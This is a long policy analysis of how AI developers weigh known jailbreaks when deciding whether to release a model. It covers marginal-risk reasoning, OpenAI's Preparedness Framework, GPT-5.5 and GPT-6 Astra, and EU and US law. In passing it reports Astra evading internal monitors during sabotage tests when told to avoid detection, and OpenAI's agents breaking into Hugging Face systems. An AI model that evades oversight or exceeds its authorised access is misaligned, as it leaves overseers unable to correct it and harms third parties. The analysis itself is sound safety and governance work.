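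Security firms' records of real intrusions can at least show how ordinary cybercriminals work and where they get stuck. Past experience gives little reassurance about catastrophes. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophic misuse would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about one a year. The models that attackers could use in those years were also weaker than the one awaiting release.

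### Whether other models would help anyway

A developer can accept that a jailbreak works and still argue that releasing the model adds little risk, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. This argument is about marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models in this way.

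The argument is sometimes right. If a free and well-known model already answers the same requests equally well, the fourth term of the misuse formula is close to zero, and delaying the release protects almost nobody. Timm and colleagues also point out that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could switch to another, but they conclude that every developer should therefore meet a minimum standard.

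Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable competitor. Attackers must know that the competitor's model will help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose that 70 of 100 attackers would find and use the competitor's model. The other 30 could still misuse a better-known model with the same weakness, so the competitor's model reduces the added risk by only 70%.

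The comparison is also hard to make from outside. Developers don't always publish their safeguards, and they struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Checking a single jailbreak is easier, because a tester can send the same requests to other models and ask experts to compare the answers. But similar answers to a few requests don't prove that the other model is as helpful across a whole domain. The baseline can also change suddenly if the competitor fixes its model.

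Even a correct comparison gives a bad result if every developer relies on it. Suppose three companies have similar models, and misuse costs $90 million a year if at least one model has weak safeguards, but $10 million if all three have strong ones. Each company sees that the other two have weak safeguards and calculates that strengthening its own would save nothing. Each is correct, but together they leave $80 million of avoidable damage a year. Their mistake is to treat each other's safeguards as fixed when all three are using the same argument, which lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

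The same thing can happen gradually. If each release adds 5% to the total risk and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, the total doubles after fifteen releases, although no single step looks alarming. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would reveal the increase. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that the world's risks change for reasons unrelated to AI.

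A developer's marginal risk can also be small when the total risk is very large. If each of three developers independently had an 80% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would be 99.2%. Removing one developer would lower it only to 96%, so each could claim to add about three percentage points to a near-certain disaster. In *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant reasons that with three to ten leading developers, each one's share should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another participant doubts this, and the example above supports the doubt.

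Some courts have dealt with a similar defence. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all five would be liable.

A release team can use the comparison without relying on it alone. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper on developers' safety policies, recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. Reporting the added risk against both baselines, with and without those models, would be better still. If a jailbreak adds almost nothing to what current models allow but a great deal to what was possible in 2023, delaying this one release may do little good, and several developers will have to act to reduce the risk.

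## How developers write and apply release criteria

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs both an estimate of misuse and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Developers try to set this limit in advance by writing release criteria, the conditions a model must meet before release. Typically, a model that reaches a certain risk level must have certain safeguards. Testers check how well those safeguards work, and a named person or group decides whether the results are good enough.

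### OpenAI's "medium" rule

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), evaluators scored each model on four kinds of risk, with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every score with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if all those scores were "high" or lower.

The definitions of medium and high show what the company was prepared to accept.

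| Kind of risk | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Develops valuable attacks on well-protected targets by itself, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Gives such help to anyone with basic training, or enables an expert to develop a new threat |
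| Persuasion | Writes about as persuasively as a typical person | Persuades as effectively as someone who can change opinion across a country |
| Autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended AI research that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

This rule did not require any safeguards before OpenAI sold a medium model, even one that made professional attackers more than twice as fast. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

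Jailbreaks affected the rule's outcome only if a model scored medium because of its safeguards rather than its limited abilities. Evaluators scored a model with safeguards by repeating the capability tests on it and looking for the "worst known case". Suppose a model scored high for cybersecurity without safeguards, but medium with them because it refused the most dangerous tasks. If a tester then found a jailbreak that got it to do those tasks, the worst known case would be high again, and on a strict reading OpenAI would have had to fix the problem before release. A jailbreak that unlocked only a few minor tasks might have left the score at medium.

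OpenAI illustrated the process with an imaginary model that reaches high risk for persuasion. Staff add safeguards and repeat the tests until the remaining risk is medium. If the company can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms the result. The model then goes on sale.

OpenAI also counted restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible safeguard. A model that failed the test for public release could therefore still pass it for release to a small group of customers.

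### What replaced "medium" in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which had played no operational part in its work, according to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The two remaining levels, High and Critical, concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

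| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk with safeguards is medium or lower | For High and Critical models, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk with safeguards is high or lower | Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development too |
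| Test of safeguards | Repeat the capability tests on the protected model | Measure how well each safeguard works |
| Numeric limit for jailbreaks | None | None |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The same |

The change affected the two kinds of medium model differently. A model whose own abilities would once have been rated medium is now below High, so the framework requires no safeguards for it, although OpenAI has other measures against lesser harms. A more dangerous model that relies on safeguards must now have its risk "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI doesn't define how small the remaining risk has to be. The old rule described what a medium risk looked like, so a critic could compare that description with what a jailbroken model did.

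The new method, which tests refusals, monitoring and access limits separately, is probably better than repeating capability tests on a protected model because it shows where the protection comes from. OpenAI now considers the repeated tests a flawed approach, probably because a model can get a low score by refusing the test questions, even if an attacker could get past those refusals in minutes.

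OpenAI notes that this version's paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's choice of which risks to track.

### How test results become a decision

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI first tests what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Testers use a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, with the strongest settings and the best available tools, so the result already allows for a successful jailbreak. Most of these tests are automated and have preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold.

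The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee can conclude that the model has reached the High or Critical threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs closer study, such as laboratory trials or expert red-teaming. If the model has reached a threshold, staff list the plausible ways severe harm could happen. They choose safeguards for each one, decide how to measure those safeguards and set a pass mark.

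For deliberate misuse, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a route to harm is closed:

- Users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitoring stops misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- The people who have access won't misuse the model.

OpenAI requires at least one of these arguments for every plausible route it knows about. Only the first depends on resistance to jailbreaks, so the company can release a model with known jailbreaks if it is confident in its monitoring or its choice of users.

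An invented example shows how much judgement remains. Suppose a model is High for biology, and staff have set these pass marks:

| What testers measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak | At least 40 | 25 |
| Share of red-teamers' accounts that monitoring suspends within a day | At least 95% | 97% |
| Days needed to block a newly reported jailbreak | At most 3 | 2 |

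The model failed the first test and passed the others. The committee could decide that good monitoring makes up for the weaker refusals and recommend release. It could ask for another test, since a 97% average doesn't show whether monitoring catches people who use this particular jailbreak. Or it could recommend stronger safeguards or a smaller group of users. The framework allows all three responses. If reviewers had rated the new technique medium, the committee could consider that, but no rule links a technique's rating to an outcome.

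The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, appoints the committee's members, and can act without consulting them. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for a release, but that person also has to worry about the company's revenue and competitors.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done so, find that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. These conditions would limit a race to weaken protections, but the first two depend on the kind of comparison that Williams and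 colleagues found difficult to make.

### What a numeric limit would add

xAI included a number in its 2025 framework, which called for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. The advantage of such a limit is that a company can clearly fail it. If outsiders know the requests and the method of testing, they can repeat the test and show that the model doesn't qualify.

A developer that sets a 5% limit on harmful answers also needs to choose a sample size. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60 requests with no harmful answers to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. If two of the 60 requests produced harmful answers, the measured rate would be 3.3%, which is within the limit, but the true rate could still be about 10%.

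Whether a model meets a 5% limit also depends on how testers word the requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, so up to 8.5% may have succeeded. The same model might easily stay under the limit on plainly worded requests. A limit on the success rate means little unless the company also specifies which attacks testers use and how many tries they get.

OpenAI's approach avoids applying a single number to every safeguard, when that number might suit one and not another. OpenAI could still publish the pass marks it sets for each model. Readers could then see whether a result met the standard the company chose before the test.

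### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The blog *AI Safety Research Digest* (F41LUR3-F1R57, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its preparations included internal and external red-teaming, targeted tests of advanced cyber and biological abilities, and feedback from nearly 200 partners with early access. In the same month, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours.

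The finding doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule. The conditions for High presumably applied to GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February and its first at Critical was GPT-6 Astra. Those conditions don't require a model to be free of universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's list of possible evidence about safeguards includes how much red-teamers achieve with given resources and how quickly the company blocks a known jailbreak. Six hours of expert work is evidence of the first kind, but OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether six hours was too short.

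OpenAI has treated jailbreaks found in testing as problems to fix before release. In 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse after each round. The two teams were in contact about once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August. This approach is sensible because the developer learns how the safeguards failed while it can still change them. But the expert has to start again on the repaired model to show that the next jailbreak would take longer than six hours to find, because fixing the first one doesn't show this.

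OpenAI also offered a public bounty for universal jailbreaks when it published the GPT-5.5 system card. F41LUR3-F1R57 infers that the company thought one might exist, and treats the bounty as evidence of research rather than of failed policy. That is fair, since a company that pays people to search will learn about more weaknesses than one that doesn't. However, if OpenAI can release a model whether or not anyone finds a universal jailbreak, the search helps improve the model but is not a release criterion.

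### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of the framework because OpenAI had not finished writing the rules for a model at that level. For cybersecurity, the 2025 text called for OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified suitable standards for safeguards and security. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

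On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily told the US government about the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training and evaluation continued.

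On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later.

Whether this followed the framework is debatable. The framework's wording for Critical cyber models was "halt", while OpenAI slowed development and continued parts of it. But the halt applies only until the company has specified a standard, which it could have done internally. Another part of the framework allows development of a Critical model if its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did hold back valuable work and strengthen its protections before release, as the framework required, but it did not publish the updated framework it had expected to have by then.

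OpenAI came closest to publishing a standard in its 1 September announcement. It wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorization. OpenAI didn't attach pass marks to these goals.

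### Why OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient

OpenAI relied on all three kinds of argument. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, making the model harder to misuse. It set stricter refusals and monitored more context for accounts that seemed risky. It also gave different groups of users access to different abilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release refuses advanced work such as writing a demonstration attack for a software flaw. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for such work and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

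Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits also stop some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies that want to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI expected the limits to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

The published refusal percentages may exaggerate Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. They do if they come from the fixed set of jailbreak prompts described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), or from a similar set. Attacking models wrote those prompts to break earlier GPT models, which is part of the reason older models do badly on them. OpenAI tried to make the test more representative of new attacks by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

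A second test in the system card is closer to what a release team needs. Attackers adapt to Astra's replies over several messages, and the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. Both tests used the model without its production safeguards, so an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers. But doing better than earlier models doesn't show that Astra is resistant enough for a model rated Critical, since the earlier models were less dangerous when jailbroken.

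OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a result that weakens the case for monitoring. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI was studying misbehaviour by the model itself, but a user who got past the refusals might be able to give the same instruction. Monitoring that also checks users' requests and the model's actions would be less vulnerable to this.

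The limited access seems to be the best-supported part of the decision. It reduces the number of people who can try to misuse the most dangerous functions, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on how the company chose its jailbreak prompts. However, the standard version has the same underlying abilities, so limiting access protects against misuse by the general public only if that version's refusals hold.

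### Whether the promised rewrite has appeared

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The title refers to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI gave no date for the new version, which does not appear to have come out by the start of December 2026. In November, OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels for GPT-6.2 Astra.

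Two other OpenAI documents are easy to confuse with the rewrite. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for those practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the protections the company uses during research, internal use and public release.

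In the 2025 text, OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and updating it if necessary. OpenAI could have reviewed it without making any visible change. But the current text still requires the company to halt development of a Critical cyber model until standards exist, although it has released such a model.

### Criticism of the criteria

The most common complaint is that the wording commits the company to very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, praises the 2025 version's clearer structure but objects that it specifies no level of assurance for safeguards, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claims that the company strengthened the requirements for minimizing risk. Both can be right, because the 2025 version requires more documents and more detailed tests than the previous one,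 but the company still decides for each model how much protection is enough.

Some flexibility is reasonable. OpenAI describes its list of safeguards and tests as illustrative because many of the techniques need further research. A fixed limit written in 2025 might have been based on attacks that nobody uses any more. This is a reason to change the pass marks as tests improve, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI shouldn't publish the ones it used for a particular release. The assessment of twelve providers' frameworks showed that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

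Critics also object that the companies judge themselves. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, describes Astra and Anthropic's Mythos as similarly powerful on the tests they share, although OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Anthropic put Mythos in a lower category of its own framework. The blogger argues that each company "measures with its own ruler" and that a Critical rating is also good advertising. Both ratings could be right, because the companies' categories may describe different things. For the same reason, a buyer can't use the labels to decide which model is more dangerous.

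OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A standing arrangement would improve on the 2025 framework, under which outside testing takes place only when OpenAI considers it warranted and can find suitable testers. The assessors can make a weak safeguard harder to ignore, but under the framework the chief executive still makes the release decision.

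A company can also change its criteria when they become inconvenient. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage policies and misuse investigations. As a result, a jailbreak that produces highly effective propaganda no longer counts against a release under the framework, however severe its rating. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another LessWrong post, objects that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

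Some changes made the rules stricter. In 2023, a model could qualify as Critical for cybersecurity by developing working attacks of every severity across "all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed this to many well-protected critical systems, a lower threshold that brings in the strictest rules sooner. For biology, it loosened the definition by dropping a clause that had made a model Critical if it could help anyone create a known threat. It is reasonable to revise definitions that began as guesses, but a change made just as a model is about to cross a threshold is suspicious, so it matters whether the company publishes a new rule before it evaluates the model.

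OpenAI says companies need shared criteria. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed on 1 December that companies be required to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI argues that this would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. It points out that it paused its own training without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

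The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Even a reliable measure would only determine when a company has to prove its safeguards work. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as proof, including how long a model should withstand an expert trying to jailbreak it.

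## What laws and official codes require

A medium jailbreak rating doesn't by itself make a release unlawful in the European Union or the United States. The EU's AI Act, its accompanying Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the US executive order of June 2026 set no severity level for jailbreaks and no maximum attack success rate. Summaries of the newer laws in New York and Illinois, which largely follow California's, mention no such limits.

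These laws and codes instead require developers of the most capable models to look for severe risks, choose safeguards, and record or publish what they did. Releasing a model with a medium jailbreak rating can still break the law if the developer hardly tested the model or ignored a condition in its own published policy.

| Text | Force | Main provisions that affect jailbreaks | Jailbreak limit |
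|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Decide whether risk is acceptable; safeguards that withstand jailbreaking | None |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety policy and follow it; report incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | None in published summaries |
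| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, in part from January 2028 | Similar to California, with yearly outside audits | None in published summaries |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Government access to a model before release | None; the capability test is classified |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits | None |

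### Testing and mitigation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, rights or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

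Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

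Searching for jailbreaks is a form of adversarial testing. A developer that found a medium jailbreak, documented it and acted on it is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that reports no jailbreaks because it barely looked. But Article 55 doesn't define how small the remaining risk must be, so a developer has to turn to the Code of Practice for that.

### How the Code of Practice treats acceptable risk

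Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign it must show compliance another way. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

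A company that signs the Code decides whether a model's risk is acceptable in five steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four always count: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation.
2. It defines measurable tiers for each of these risks, mainly in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
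3. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
4. It compares the test results with the tiers and leaves an allowance for error.
5. It goes ahead only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the release or withholds the model, and then assesses the risk again.

The Code calls the allowance in the fourth step a safety margin, a term also used for the band of harmless requests that a classifier blocks, which is unrelated. The allowance covers weak tests, improvements in the model's abilities after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. Its size can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a developer accepts a model's biological risk only if an expert needs at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and the expert in the test needed 50. Subtracting a quarter because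 real attackers may be more skilled leaves 37.5 hours, and the model fails. Subtracting a tenth leaves 45 hours, and it passes. The Code lets the developer choose the size but requires it to justify the choice.

The Code requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. Its two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Developers must consider how they release a model when judging what is sufficient, so the same medium rating might be good enough for a model that only a few vetted companies can use, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

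The rating then becomes evidence in the Safety and Security Model Report. According to BCLP, a law firm, companies that sign the Code must give this report to the AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks. The company must also justify its decision to proceed and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If a technique is rated medium only because it is secret, the company should include its publication among those conditions. If the justification fails, the company must update the report.

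The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

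The Commission can use these powers to check a rating. If a developer reports a medium residual risk and the Commission's experts find a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, the developer will have to explain why its own testers did not find it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it is the first state law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It requires certain large developers to publish how they manage risk, be more open about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

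Many medium jailbreaks fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires the model to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that helps a criminal write code for a cyberattack the criminal directs would probably not qualify, even if the damage were large. However, Anthropic's and the Frontier Model Forum's draft severity scales were designed to rate this kind of help.

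The law and the scales also use different baselines. SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form, but only from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The baseline on Anthropic's scale includes other models. So a developer could fairly give a biological jailbreak a low score because a rival's model provides the same answers, but it couldn't claim the SB 53 exclusion on that basis.

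A rating has more legal effect when it appears in a developer's own policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) explains that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments. If a developer's published policy rules out release until all known jailbreaks rated medium or higher are fixed, releasing a model with a known medium jailbreak would break the policy, and probably the law. If the policy mentions only high and critical jailbreaks, the same release complies.

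This gives companies a reason to write vague policies. California's attorney general could much more easily prove that a company broke a numeric limit, such as xAI's, than that OpenAI broke its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. A developer that publishes its pass marks therefore takes on more legal risk than one that keeps them private, although its policy is more useful to everyone else.

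Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, also objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists civil penalties among the law's provisions. The penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

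New York came closer to a legal limit on releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could have argued that a serious unfixed jailbreak met that description. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The final version dates from March 2026 and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. New York's attorney general will enforce it, and IRMI notes that private citizens can't sue under it.

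Illinois has gone further than the other two in requiring outside checks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) reports that SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, is the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new or substantially modified model. Franco's attacks broke Fable 5.1 more often than they broke its predecessor. If an update like this counts as a substantial modification, the developer can't rely on the old report.

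According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but developers won't need a safety policy or an audit under it until January 2028. The firm considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The firm's view seems more accurate for a release decision, since one well-kept set of documents could serve all three states, though the differences between the laws matter more when something goes wrong.

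### When a jailbreak becomes a reportable incident

A jailbreak that a red-teamer finds in testing is not an incident under the EU or California definitions. In the EU, a serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's list includes harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model escapes its developer's control. It also includes one kind of incident that doesn't require injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

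Reporting deadlines depend on the harm and the jurisdiction, not on the severity of the jailbreak technique. According to BCLP, the Code allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Illinois Senate GOP (2026) reports that developers in Illinois must notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

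Suppose that on a Monday in 2027 a developer learns that a jailbroken model, acting by itself, has shut down a regional power network and caused more than $1 billion in damage. If the network is in the EU, a developer that follows the Code would have to report the shutdown there by Wednesday. If it is in the United States, reports to New York and Illinois would probably be due by Thursday, and California's would be due 15 days after the discovery. A developer that waits until Tuesday to start working out whether the harm qualifies would have little time before the first deadline.

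According to IRMI, a New York report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI's list doesn't include the jailbreak's rating, but the rating may help explain how the attack worked, and investigators may ask why the developer left a medium jailbreak unfixed.

According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, a federal task force also told AI companies in October to report incidents of models behaving in unauthorized ways. The instruction concerns a model's own misbehaviour more than misuse by its users, but a jailbreak could cause either.

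### The 30-day federal review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary government review of the most capable models. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. If those partners get the model weeks before the public does, the review has to start that much earlier relative to the public release.

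The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or approval requirement, so a developer can decline the review, or release a model that worries the reviewers, without breaking the order. But the government has other powers. Fortune (2026) reports that the government used export controls in June to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market, so a company might reasonably treat a voluntary review as hard to refuse.

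The threshold for coverage is based on what a model can do, so a medium jailbreak rating doesn't determine whether the model is covered. The reviewers could still test the safeguards once they have access. The White House has decided not to publish the framework, so nobody outside the process can tell whether the reviewers run such tests or what result would satisfy them.

Fortune quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called that decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Semafor is less critical. It argues that the science of AI safety is so young that there is little worth hiding, and sees the review mainly as a way for the government to learn early what new models can do. It also notes that officials have good reason to keep knowledge of offensive cyber abilities private.

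That is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, since a published list of attacks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It doesn't apply to the criteria, because the government could announce that it checks resistance to jailbreaks, and how much expert effort it expects a model to withstand, without revealing any attacks.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. A person who jailbreaks a model for this purpose is committing a crime, whatever the jailbreak's rating.

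### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It commits each company to four layers of control: the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process (quoted at length in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

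Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies have agreed to meet and develop standards, so those meetings could produce a shared definition of a medium jailbreak.

Until then, the outside audits may reveal little about jailbreaks. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work "as intended", so their findings depend on what the company intended. If it designed its classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks and accepted some narrow ones, an auditor could truthfully report that they work as intended even though a medium jailbreak still works. A useful audit would also state what the controls were not designed to stop.

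### Developers and the companies that build on their models

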